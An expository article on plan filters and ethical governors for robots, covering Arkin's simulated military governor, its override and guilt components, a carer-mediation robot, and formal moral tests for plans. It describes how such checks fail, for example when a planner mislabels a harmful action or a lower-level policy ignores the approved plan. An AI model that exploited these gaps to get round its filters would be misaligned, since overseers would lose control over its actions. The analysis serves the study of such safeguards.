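# Removing Unethical Plans Before a Robot Acts: How Plan Filters Work and Where They Fail

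## What a plan filter is and where it sits in a robot

A plan filter is a part of a robot's control software that checks the robot's possible plans against a set of rules and removes every plan that breaks one. It runs after another component, the planner, has produced one or more ways to reach the robot's goal, and before the robot acts. The rules, which engineers usually call constraints, can concern safety, law, or ethics more broadly, such as a ban on deceiving a patient. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to make computers act within moral rules, have worked on such filters since about 2006, and armed robots were an early application. Engineers now add similar components, mostly called guardrails, to robots that plan with language models.

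### From a goal to a movement

Most robots turn a person's instruction into movement in several steps. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a controller with three levels that roughly matches most existing designs. The top level generates a long-term goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level turns the goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. The lowest level turns each task into motor actions, so opening the door becomes raising the arm to the doorknob and turning the wrist joint.

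Researchers arrived at this arrangement after earlier designs ran into practical problems. Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that until about 1985 most researchers gave a robot separate systems for sensing, planning and execution, and ran them strictly in that order. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and when one step went wrong the robot carried on with the next. Rodney Brooks's Subsumption architecture of 1986 dropped the plans and connected sensors to motors through small reactive modules. This made robots fast but seems to have limited what they could do. For example, Herbert, a robot that fetched soda cans in an office, has no flawless run on record. Around 1990 several groups independently settled on a compromise in which a slow deliberator makes plans, a fast controller runs feedback loops from sensors to motors, and a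 sequencer between them chooses which loop to run.

Gat explains the division into three parts by what each part stores. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores a record of the past, and the deliberator stores predictions. When those predictions go out of date, so does a filter's verdict on a plan.

Robots that learn their movements from data still separate slow planning from fast control. According to *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), many designs that look different share the same loop. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, picks an instruction in words, and a vision-language-action model turns that instruction and the current camera images into motor actions. The vision-language model takes a lot of computation, so it runs much less often than the action model. In π0.5, one of the systems in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a single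 model does both jobs, first predicting a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then a short run of actions. The split is largely for speed. HiRT, also in the survey, uses a slow vision-language model to guide a fast vision policy, and its success on dynamic tasks rose from 48% to 75%.

### Where the filter can go

In a hypothetical case, a home robot must carry a bowl of hot soup to the dining room. A person with poor sight is in its way, walking towards an open cellar hatch. The planner proposes three plans. Plan A takes the shortest path and pushes the person aside, Plan B goes round the person, and Plan C waits until the way is clear.

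A filter could test the goal, the tasks or the motor actions. The goal "soup in the dining room" breaks no rule, so a filter that tested only its wording would let it through however the robot got the soup there. Vanderelst and Winfield avoid this problem with their Ethical Layer, a separate component that simulates behaviour before the robot executes it. The layer contains a model of the robot's own controller, which translates a goal or a task into actions. A simulator then predicts the results of those actions, so the same test works at all three levels. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues put a later version of the layer between tasks and actions, because tasks best fit the rules they had chosen. The soup plans also consist of tasks. It is much easier to write a rule about pushing somebody aside than to express that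 rule in wheel speeds.

Testing the motor actions instead has the advantage that no later stage can undo the test. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot needs to test both plans and actions. Their decision gate screens plans and sends rejected ones back for replanning, while their action gate keeps motor commands within physical limits. They point out that a physical filter cannot infer from context that handing over a knife is dangerous, and that a component that reasons about context cannot prevent collisions in real time. Researchers call a filter on single actions a shield when the actions come from a learned policy, which is a trained mapping from sensor readings to motor commands.

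A robot's movements may also not match the task it was given. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) examines robots whose lower-level policy receives a plan but can usually also draw on the planner's internal representation of the images and the instruction. Training does not force such a policy to use the plan. Erasing the plan did not lower the success rate with one method of feeding it in, but lowered it by 7.4 percentage points with another, which injects the goal into every layer of the action network. A robot that ignores its plan could get approval for one plan and then carry out another. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore calls for any constraint on plans to be translatable into input that the lower-level policy can use.

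### The definition

Let *P* be the set of candidate plans, meaning the plans that reach the filter at one decision, and let *K* be the set of constraints. For each plan and each constraint there is a test, which uses the robot's current information about its surroundings and returns "violated" or "not violated". The filter *F* is then

*F*(*P*, *K*) = { *p* ∈ *P* : *p* violates no *k* ∈ *K* }.

The plans in *F*(*P*, *K*) are the permitted plans. In the soup case, *P* is {A, B, C}. If *K* contains only the constraint "do not push a person", the filter returns {B, C}, and the planner or some other component chooses between them.

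The filter's output is always a subset of the plans the planner proposes. Suppose the planner never proposed plan D, in which the robot puts the soup down, warns the person and blocks the way to the hatch. No choice of constraints can then make the filter return D.

Adding a constraint can only shrink the filter's output or leave it unchanged. A ban on carrying hot liquid past a person would remove B, and a rule against letting hot food sit would remove C. The filter would then return no plans, and the robot would need a fallback, such as stopping or asking somebody.

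The filter also checks each plan independently of the others. Plan A would fail even if it were the only candidate, or if B and C were worse in some way that no constraint covers.

Often *P* has just one member, and the filter acts as a gate that either passes or blocks it. *EMBGuard* (2026), a guardrail for robots and other embodied agents, is one example. It is a trained function that takes an image of the scene and one candidate action, and returns a yes-or-no risk verdict, the category of risk, and a description of the hazard. The definition of a filter requires only the verdict, which is enough to remove the action.

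A filter can meet this definition even if its tests are inaccurate. A false accept is a plan that passes despite violating a constraint, and a false reject is a plan that fails without violating any. In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) trained a small language model to classify descriptions of acts as acceptable or unacceptable, so that a simulated robot arm would either carry out its task or move to a safe pose. On held-out examples, the classifier wrongly accepted 419 of 1,285 unacceptable cases, about a third, and wrongly rejected 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones. Those examples came from a general dataset of everyday moral judgements, so the error rates may differ for robot tasks, but a filter with rates like these would offer weak protection.

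One objection to the definition is that it treats each decision separately. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, worry that systems used in therapy and schools can gradually go wrong through a series of individually acceptable steps. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) objects that ethical governors and their successors evaluate single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of deviations instead. But a constraint such as "Do not make this person wait a third time" can refer to the past and still fit the formula, provided the robot keeps the necessary record.

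### Removing, ranking and proposing

Removing a plan requires a yes-or-no verdict, ranking plans requires a score or an ordering, and proposing a plan requires a way to generate a new one. People who write about ethical robots often don't distinguish these tasks, partly because one component may do all three.

Ranking plans and removing them produce different results when all the candidates are bad. If plan A is the only candidate, a ranking puts it at the top and the robot pushes the person, whereas a filter removes it and returns nothing. When several plans are acceptable, such as B and C, a filter passes them all but gives no reason to prefer one. HERA, a research system that can run several ethical theories, can both rank and filter. *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018) explains that under utilitarianism, HERA compares the available actions and selects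 the one with the highest overall utility. Under a Kantian principle, it writes the ethical constraints as a logical formula and vetoes any action that does not satisfy it.

A filter can also use a score to decide what to remove. The governor for the robot arm computes a risk number, *R* = 0.6 × (probability that the act is unsafe) + 0.2 × (the classifier's uncertainty) + 0.2 × (the variance of its output probabilities), and blocks the task if *R* reaches a fixed threshold. This is filtering rather than ranking because the program never compares two tasks.

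Vanderelst and Winfield use a separate generation module to propose plans. Their example is close to plan D. The evaluation module finds that opening the door to room 221 would hit somebody, and the generation module uses that finding to propose warning the person first. According to Bremner and colleagues, a layer without such a module can evaluate only the behaviours that the ordinary controller proposes. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) found that most of the implementations they surveyed veto or rank an underlying system's plans, though several of the designers acknowledged a need to suggest new ones.

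Careful surveys can also confuse filtering plans with proposing them. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes how Vanderelst and Winfield's robot interrupts its controller's plan and creates new goals to reduce harm. A few sentences later, Nallur summarizes the component as telling the robot what not to do, rather than what to do. This summary fits a filter but leaves out the new goals the robot created.

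### Where the idea came from

The logical version dates from around 2006. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello asked how anyone could know in advance that a hospital or battlefield robot would behave ethically. They proposed letting robots perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible" in a deontic logic, a formal language for obligation, permission and prohibition. This is stricter than the definition above. If the program can prove neither that a plan is permissible nor that it breaks a rule, their method rejects the plan, while a filter that looks for violations allows it.

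Their second condition was that robots perform their obligatory actions, subject to ties and conflicts. No filter can guarantee this, because removing plans never causes a robot to do anything in particular. This main limitation of filtering was therefore on record almost from the start.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, brought the idea to armed robots in a 2007 technical report. In its abstract, reproduced in FoAM's *robot ethics*, he distinguishes suppressing unethical behaviour after the robot has generated it from designing behaviour with ethical constraints from the outset. The suppressing component became the ethical governor. Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). Who built the first working system depends on what counts as one. Dennis and Fisher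 say Arkin's group generally gets the credit, while Nallur credits Bringsjord and colleagues with the first rule-based governors.

Much of this literature describes its aim in terms from the philosopher James Moor. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) sorts machines into four kinds of ethical agent. Ethical impact agents merely have effects that matter morally, as a watch does when it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safeguards built into their design, and Moor's example is a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what should be done, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

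A plan filter does not fit neatly into this scheme. Dennis and Fisher count Arkin's governor as explicit, since it reasons with rules that its program represents as rules. But a plain filter does not resolve conflicts between principles; if two constraints together rule out every plan, it returns the empty set. A robot with one hard-wired ban on pushing people looks more like the cash machine. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree, and filters seem to be a good example. Dennis and Slavkovik think implicit agents are the better choice where they are adequate, because engineers can evaluate their moral choices during construction. Explicit agents become necessary when the surroundings are too complex or unpredictable for that, as may well be the case in a house with an open cellar hatch.

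In the soup case, the filter has removed plan A, so the robot will go round the person or wait. Either way, the person keeps walking towards the hatch. Is removing bad plans enough for ethical action if none of the proposed plans is good? What should the robot do if the constraints also remove plans B and C? And how do the filter and the planner affect each other? Repeated rejection may lead the planner to produce better plans, or only plans that pass the test.

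## Arkin's ethical governor, step by step

Arkin's group built the ethical governor to stop an armed robot from carrying out attacks that break the laws of war. It sits between the robot's control software and its actuators. The name comes from the device James Watt invented to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The US Army Research Office funded the work. The prototype, which the group described in 2009, ran only in simulation.

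For the most part, the governor is a plan filter with one candidate plan. The robot's behavioural controller, roughly the fast layer in Gat's scheme, proposes a response ρ to the situation. If ρ is lethal, the governor checks whether it belongs to the set of ethical lethal responses. If it doesn't, the governor replaces it with the null response, written ø, and the robot does not attack. The robot can keep moving after a null response, and in the prototype the aircraft continued its mission. In a later overview, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012), the governor can also substitute an acceptable alternative, though the worked example still ends in a plain refusal.

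### A proposed attack at a funeral

In one of the group's simulated scenarios, an unmanned aircraft on patrol finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where the mission allows attacks. The controller proposes an attack, as it does for any enemy it identifies. The group designed the controller that way to give the governor attacks to stop.

The governor's evidence generator first produces true-or-false statements from the sensor readings, the proposed response, the boundaries of the mission area and any outside intelligence. For the funeral, these include "Target Is Discriminated", meaning the robot has identified the target as an enemy, and "Target In Proximity of a Cultural Landmark". The generator writes the statements to a shared memory, the evidence blackboard, and recomputes them whenever the controller sends a new response.

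In the design, the perception system attaches a certainty λ to each object it recognises, and people set a threshold τ for each class of object before the mission. If λ is below τ, the target is not eligible for attack, but the robot can manoeuvre to get better evidence. If λ is above τ, the later tests treat the identification as a fact, whether it barely cleared the threshold or was nearly certain.

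Next, the governor fetches the active constraints from two stores. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which rarely change, and nobody can edit it without a special two-key permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, which are the military's instructions for a particular mission. Each constraint is a record, and the one that matters at the funeral looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
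|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | A ban, in ordinary language, on attacking cultural property such as religious buildings |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

A seventh field, the classification, records the constraint's class, such as discrimination or proportionality. The governor uses these classes to order the constraints.

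The governor uses only the logical form in its test. The descriptions let a commander read why the governor refused. In this record the two differ slightly, because the description bans attacks on cultural property and the logical form bans attacks on any identified target near it. The logical form is stricter, so the robot will refuse too often. If an engineer coded a rule too loosely, the governor would allow attacks that the description forbids.

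The constraint interpreter then runs its tests in a fixed order, but only if the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and a person has accepted responsibility.

1. **Identification.** Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
2. **Prohibitions.** Is every active prohibition false?
3. **Obligations.** Is at least one active obligation true?
4. **Proportionality.** Is there a way to attack that keeps the harm in proportion to the target's importance?

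A single "no" suppresses the attack. At the funeral, the first answer is yes, but the governor counts the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the attack fails the check. The interpreter sends a suppression message to the gateway in front of the actuators. It also reports the failed constraint to the deliberative system, the robot's slow planner, so that the planner or a human commander can look for another plan. The scenario ends there, without showing a new plan.

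In one case, the algorithm does more than refuse. If an attack would violate a prohibition because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

### Obligations that cannot start an action

Let *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ be the active prohibitions and *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ the active obligations. Leaving proportionality aside, the governor permits an attack on an identified target exactly when

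not *f*₁ and … and not *f*ₘ and (*o*₁ or … or *o*ₙ).

A single true prohibition is enough to block the attack, and the part in brackets needs only one true obligation to be satisfied. If the mission has no active obligations, the bracket is false and the governor blocks every attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) chose this deliberately. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, they hold that a lethal action must be obligatory "and not solely permissible", partly because this helps to establish who is responsible. The operator reads and accepts each obligation before the mission, so a person has approved the reason for every attack.

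An obligation is normally a reason to act, but the governor evaluates its obligations only after the controller has proposed an attack. If the controller proposes nothing, the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" can be true for the whole flight without any effect, because the governor, like any filter, cannot start an action itself.

Arkin's obligations therefore work as exceptions to a general ban on attacking. The robot may not attack unless one of these conditions holds. Put that way, the obligations fit the definition of a filter, but adding one, unlike adding a prohibition, can only let more attacks through. Bringsjord and colleagues use a similar default, under which robots may do only what they can prove permissible.

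### The search for a less harmful version

The proportionality test goes beyond a yes-or-no verdict. The governor takes an attack that has passed the other tests and searches through variants of it, which differ in the means the robot uses and the position it acts from. It starts with the most effective means. Let *V* be the variants available with that means, and let *h*(*v*) be the estimated harm of a variant, which combines predicted casualties with damage to buildings. The governor looks for

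*v*\* = the variant in *V* with the smallest *h*(*v*), among those for which every prohibition is false.

If *h*(*v*\*) is within the limit for that target, the governor adopts *v*\*. Otherwise it moves to a less effective means and searches again, and when it runs out of means it suppresses the attack. The limit depends on military necessity, a score from 1 to 5 for how important the target is. The prototype used these values, which the group describes as purely hypothetical:

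| Military necessity | Greatest collateral damage tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

At level 5 the table rules nothing out, and only the prohibitions still restrain the robot. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that a human assigns the score. That person also decides how much harm to civilians the governor will allow.

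The search is meant to follow the principle of double intention, which the group takes from the philosopher Michael Walzer. This principle requires soldiers to try to reduce harm to civilians, as well as not intend it. The algorithm only partly does this, because it minimises harm for one means at a time and stops at the first acceptable result. A gentler means further down the list might have done less harm.

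In the group's other scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The attack as first proposed violates no prohibition, and the obligation to engage convoys applies, so the governor begins searching through variants of the attack. It rejects those that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition forbids it, and those that would damage the apartment building, because the harm is too great for a target of moderate importance. It selects a variant that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

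The controller never specified this variant. The governor generated a set of alternatives, filtered them, ranked those that passed and returned one. But every alternative was an attack on the same convoy, and none involved waiting until the taxi had gone.

### What the demonstrations can support

Both scenarios are demonstrations in which the group supplied the map, the harm figures and the limits, and the simulated aircraft identified its targets correctly. The runs show that the program applies its tests in the intended order and produces the results its designers wanted, but they provide no error rates. The funeral scenario resembles a real event from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, according to an Associated Press report that Arkin and his co-authors cite. The governor reproduced a decision that people had already reached without it. Arkin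 himself claimed little more. He told Weng that the prototype was "just one way to do it" and was not intended for use in the field.

The design's largest assumption is that a robot can tell combatants from civilians and know how sure it is. Arkin and colleagues concede that robots could not yet do this in most situations when they wrote. They expected robots to overtake people eventually, since robots can process data faster, carry a wider range of sensors and draw on networks that observe a battlefield from many positions. These advantages would give robots more data, but they seem to help less with judgements the algorithm also needs, such as whether an armed person is trying to surrender. Wrong information can also defeat the governor when its logic works perfectly. If the cemetery is missing from the map, for example, the governor evaluates the prohibition as false and passes the attack.

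Arkin's answer, as he told Weng, is to use such robots only in very narrow situations, such as clearing a building, and in high-intensity wars between states rather than in counter-insurgency. The funeral seems to be an example from the kind of war he would exclude.

### Matthias's objections and Arkin's replies

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias objects to the comparison with the steam engine. An engine's owner has every reason to want the governor to work, but an army may want to carry out the attack that its robot's governor blocks. Matthias argues that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design. He adds that the design confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules, and that it leaves out conscience and dissent because it treats morality as the correction of deviations from a reference action.

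In an interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (2012), Matthias cites two rules from the rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin quotes in his book. One protects civilians and civilian objects. The other makes enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets, and Matthias reads it as covering airliners. He concludes that the rules contradict each other and cannot guide a machine.

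This example is less damaging to the governor than it looks, because the rule protecting civilians would be a prohibition, the rule about aircraft would be an obligation, and prohibitions always override obligations. A robot that recognised the airliner would hold its fire. Matthias's complaint about who writes the rules is much harder to answer. He says that a closed circle of military officials drafts them, that an impartial rule would sometimes favour the enemy, and that neither the public nor the enemy can inspect the code. If the officials choose to leave out a prohibition, no order of tests can make up for it.

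Arkin's replies to critics in the 2009 paper on responsibility predate these objections but are relevant to some of them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that nobody could justly be blamed for a war crime by an autonomous robot. Matthias had argued earlier that operators cannot predict machines that learn, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for them. Arkin and colleagues respond that people can read and correct the governor's constraints, that learning does not change them during a mission, and that the operator must accept responsibility in advance. They also say that a robot may, and perhaps must, refuse an unethical order.

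This allows some dissent, but the robot can refuse only what its constraints forbid. Matthias gives the example of Germans who refused orders under the Third Reich, but a governor programmed with that state's rules would have had no basis for refusing those orders.

The same paper describes an override, which is a practical example of Matthias's clash of interests. The final permission is the exclusive-or of the governor's verdict and the operator's override, so using the override reverses the verdict. One person can stop an attack, but releasing an attack that the governor has blocked requires two authorised people to agree and the operator to acknowledge each violated constraint. The system then reports the event to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and his co-authors suggest that it may be wise to leave out the option to release a blocked attack. An operator then couldn't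 undo a refusal, though the army would still write the rules.

Matthias later worked with several roboticists on proposals to address the secrecy. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, start from the view that a machine's motive to act ethically comes from its makers, users and regulators. They suggest coding a robot's ethics in a form that regulators can read. They also suggest fitting an "ethical black box" that records its governor's internal states for accident investigators, though armies would have to agree to both measures.

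### The components around the governor

Arkin's full architecture has three more ethical components. Ethical behavioural control places constraints inside each of the controller's behaviours, so most proposals should be acceptable before they reach the governor. The demonstrations did not include it, which is why the controller proposed an attack on a funeral. The responsibility advisor works mainly before the mission. It shows the operator every obligation, one at a time, and the operator types his or her name to accept responsibility.

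After an attack, the ethical adaptor compares the harm that the robot observes, *d*, with the harm that the governor predicted, *d̂*. If *d* − *d̂* exceeds a threshold, the adaptor raises a number that the designers call guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. The increase is *a*(β − θ), where β is a weighted sum of casualties and excess damage, θ is a threshold set for the robot, and *a* is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. Guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes. As it rises, the adaptor withdraws the most destructive means of attack first. Once guilt exceeds a maximum, the adaptor rules out every lethal response until people have reviewed what happened.

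The adaptor lets the architecture respond to false accepts, but only after the harm is done. High military necessity raises the harm that the governor tolerates beforehand, and oddly, it also lowers the penalty for exceeding the predicted harm, because the factor *a* is smaller for such missions.

### The governor for patients and carers

Arkin's group later adapted the governor for health care. Parkinson's disease can take away control of the facial muscles, and carers may misread a patient's blank expression. Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, designed a robot that sits in on conversations between patients and carers and intervenes when one goes wrong. Unlike the military governor, which tests an action the robot is about to take, this one tests what the people in the room are doing.

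If-then rules replace the constraints, and each record gains a field for the response that the rule triggers. The rules cover four prohibitions, against yelling, foul language, interrupting and withdrawn silence, and two obligations, to stay until the session ends and to keep everyone safe. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume during the first few minutes. If the patient's voice then stays more than a set margin above that average for long enough, the robot turns its head to the patient and says something like "Let's calm down now." If the same problem continues, the robot switches to a different response.

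An expert in occupational therapy reviewed the rules and asked for safety to come first and for responses that do not blame the patient. The rules themselves have a related problem. Five of the six apply only to the patient's behaviour, although the aim is to protect the dignity of both people, so a carer can shout at or insult the patient without breaking any of those five.

Shim, Arkin and Pettinati (2017), in *Intervening Ethical Governor*, put the design on a humanoid robot and filmed simulated interventions. They showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about whether the robot had responded appropriately. Such interviews can help improve the rules, but they cannot show whether the robot helps real patients and carers get on better.

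In this version, an obligation can start an action. If a patient leaves the chair before the session is over, the robot asks them to come back without a planner having to propose it first. Under the definition used for the military governor, this is no longer a plan filter, because there is no candidate plan to remove.

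## How a filter decides that a plan breaks a rule

A filter needs the rule, facts about the situation, and a prediction of what the plan will do to decide that the plan breaks the rule. Arkin's governor relied almost entirely on a rule and a fact to block the attack on the funeral, but for the convoy it also had to predict which buildings each variant would damage. Any of the three can be wrong even when the other two are right. For example, a robot with a good rule about hot soup may still scald someone if it wrongly judges that the soup is cold.

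### Bans on actions, states and outcomes

The easiest constraint to check is a ban on an action. To apply "never push a person", a program searches the plan's actions for a push. This check doesn't need to predict what the actions will cause, but it depends on how the planner labels them. If the robot would push someone on its way to the dining room, but the planner labels the movement "drive to the dining room", the program finds no push and the ban has no effect.

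A rule can ban a state instead of an action. For example, "Never come within half a metre of a person while carrying hot liquid" rules out every action that leads to that state, whatever the planner calls the action. To apply such a rule, the filter has to work out which states the robot will pass through.

Some rules concern the order of states. Suppose a robot may open the cellar hatch as long as it closes the hatch afterwards. No single state breaks this rule, because the hatch has to be open for a while. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. In the common version called linear temporal logic, G means "at every step from now on" and F means "now or at some later step". The rule becomes

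G(hatch open → F hatch closed).

A rule might require that whenever a hatch is open, it must be closed at some later step. A plan breaks this rule if it ends with the hatch open. A filter needs to see the rest of the plan to check this, because the action "open the hatch" doesn't show whether the robot will close it later. Planning researchers have applied the same idea to ethics. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) mentions that Jackson and colleagues write moral norms as constraints in PDDL3, a planning language that can express conditions on a sequence of states.

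A limit on outcomes sets how much harm, or risk of harm, a plan may cause. Arkin's table of tolerated collateral damage is one example, and "the chance of injuring anyone must stay below one in a thousand" would be another. Such a limit covers ways of doing harm that nobody thought to list. It also needs the most detailed predictions, since the filter must estimate how bad each harm would be and often how likely it is.

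### Testing a whole plan against a moral principle

A rule can take any of these forms, but they don't determine what the rule should be. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) turns each of several principles from moral philosophy into an exact test for a complete plan. The tests apply to whole plans because judging each action separately can give the wrong answer. For example, an action that makes things worse for a moment would fail a utilitarian test, even if the best possible result depended on it.

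In their model, a state is a list of facts, each action changes some of the facts, and outside events happen at set times. A modeller gives every action and every fact a number, which is negative if the action or fact is morally bad. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts. A plan then passes under each principle as follows:

- **Deontological:** no action in the plan has a negative value.
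- **Utilitarian:** no state that the robot could reach has a higher value than the plan's final state.
- **Do-no-harm:** every bad fact that holds at the end would still hold if the robot skipped some of the plan's actions, in any combination.
- **Double effect:** the plan passes the deontological test, its goal contains something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the final state has a value above zero.

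The last principle comes from an old doctrine about acts with both good and bad effects. To find out whether a harm is a means, the program deletes the harmful effect from one or more of the actions that produce it and traces the plan again. The harm was a means if the robot no longer reaches its goal, and only a side effect if it still does.

A harder version of the soup case shows how the four principles differ. The person with poor sight is about to step into the open hatch, and the robot is holding the soup with a visitor standing beside it. Let the person's safety be worth 5, a fall −5, and a burn to the person or the visitor −1. The act of throwing hot soup at somebody is itself worth −1, and everything else is worth 0. The robot has three options. It can wait, and the person falls. It can drop the soup to free its hands and close the hatch, but the soup splashes the visitor's foot.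 Or it can throw the soup at the person, who stops because of the pain.

| Plan | Final value | Deontological | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −5 | Permitted | Removed | Permitted | Removed |
| Drop the soup, close the hatch | 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Removed | Permitted |
| Throw the soup at the person | 4 | Removed | Permitted | Removed | Removed |

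Dropping the soup fails the do-no-harm test because the visitor would be unhurt if the robot skipped that action. (The program also skips closing the hatch, which the robot could not do with its hands full.) Waiting passes because there is no action to skip. Under double effect, the decisive difference between the last two plans is whether the burn is needed to prevent the fall. The robot would still close the hatch in time if the visitor were not burned, but in the other plan the person would walk on and fall without the burn.

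Lindner and colleagues find the same pattern in the two trolley problems that philosophers use as standard test cases. Diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one corresponds to dropping the soup, and pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley corresponds to throwing the soup.

The verdicts also depend on what other plans are available and on the numbers chosen. If the robot can shout a warning that the person will heed, the best reachable value rises from 4 to 5, and the utilitarian test now removes the plan of dropping the soup, although that plan has not changed. Without the warning option, if a burn counted as −6 instead of −1, dropping the soup would end at −1. Double effect would then remove the plan because the total is below zero, while the utilitarian test would still permit it because −1 is better than −5.

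One weakness of all these tests is that they assess facts only as they stand at the end of the plan. If a robot burned somebody and treated the burn before the plan finished, the do-no-harm test would let the plan through. Lindner and colleagues point out that a modeller can prevent this by adding a fact such as "somebody got burnt", which stays true once it becomes true, but the modeller has to think of adding it.

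Programs can also implement the same principle differently. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, require the benefits to exceed the harms by a chosen margin, and they test the agent's own intentions as well as its stated goal. They add that the agent should wish it did not have to act, but they leave that condition for future work because it is hard to formalise. To check whether a harm is a means to the good effect, they remove every statement about the people and objects involved in the harm and see whether the good effect disappears. They call this definition "far from perfect", and it works poorly when an action both harms and helps the same person. If a robot bruises somebody's arm while pulling them back from the hatch, removing the person also removes the rescue, so the bruise seems to count as a means. The test by Lindner and colleagues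 deletes only the bruise and classifies it as a side effect, which seems more accurate.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord intend their program to work as a checking layer on top of any system, including a neural network, that provides the quantities the program needs. These include intentions, which may be hard to extract from a learned policy.

### How long the tests take

A robot cannot wait indefinitely for a filter to decide, so it matters how fast the work grows as plans get longer. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar to show how this growth depends on the task. Picking every ingredient that tastes good on its own takes one step per ingredient. Finding the best combination of 30 ingredients by trying them all means comparing 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years at one salad per second. Computer scientists usually call a problem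 tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

Lindner and colleagues proved where each principle falls, and their results include two further tests. The first bans harm only when it is used as a means to the goal. The second, which they call Asimovian after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, rejects a plan that ends in a harm another plan would have avoided. In the soup case without a warning, all three options fail the Asimovian test.

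| Principle | What the program must rule out before it passes a plan | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | A bad action in the plan | Polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm, no harm as a means, double effect | A set of actions or effects whose removal would change the result | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian, Asimovian | Another plan that leads to a better or less harmful state | PSPACE-complete |

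For the deontological test, the program reads through the plan once. For do-no-harm, it may have to check every combination of skipped actions. The plan fails if any combination avoids the harm, and passes only if none does. This problem is "co-NP-complete", which roughly means that a combination that fails the plan can be checked quickly once found, but no known method can quickly rule out all combinations in every case.

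The utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as planning. Most computer scientists think PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The filter has to know what other plans could achieve, so it effectively needs its own planner. For the Asimovian test, the procedure in the proof calls a planner once for each harm in the final state.

Stenseke examined a much wider range of ethical problems, found most of them intractable, and concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results describe the worst case as plans grow, so they are less of a problem for filters that check short plans. A computer can quickly check the 1,024 combinations in a plan of 10 actions, but a plan of 30 has over a billion. A household robot that plans in terms of tasks such as "close the hatch" may rarely need a plan that long. The utilitarian test is harder to apply because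 even a short plan can have a vast number of alternatives, so a practical filter would probably have to compare only a few.

Engineers can also simplify the test. Krarup and colleagues count a harm as caused by the plan if it holds at the end and is a listed effect of some action in the plan. A program can check that in one pass, but the test works only if the action descriptions include all the harm. Their trolley model lists one person's death as a direct effect of pulling the lever, and has no separate trolley that moves by itself. If a modeller had listed only "the lever moves" as the effect and left the rest to outside events, the simplified test would not count the death as caused by the plan.

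### Testing the reasons for a plan

All these tests concern what a robot does and what follows from it. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, also test its reasons for acting. They define an action plan as a rule of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". From each rule, they derive statements that must be true for the action to be ethical, and observation determines whether those statements are true.

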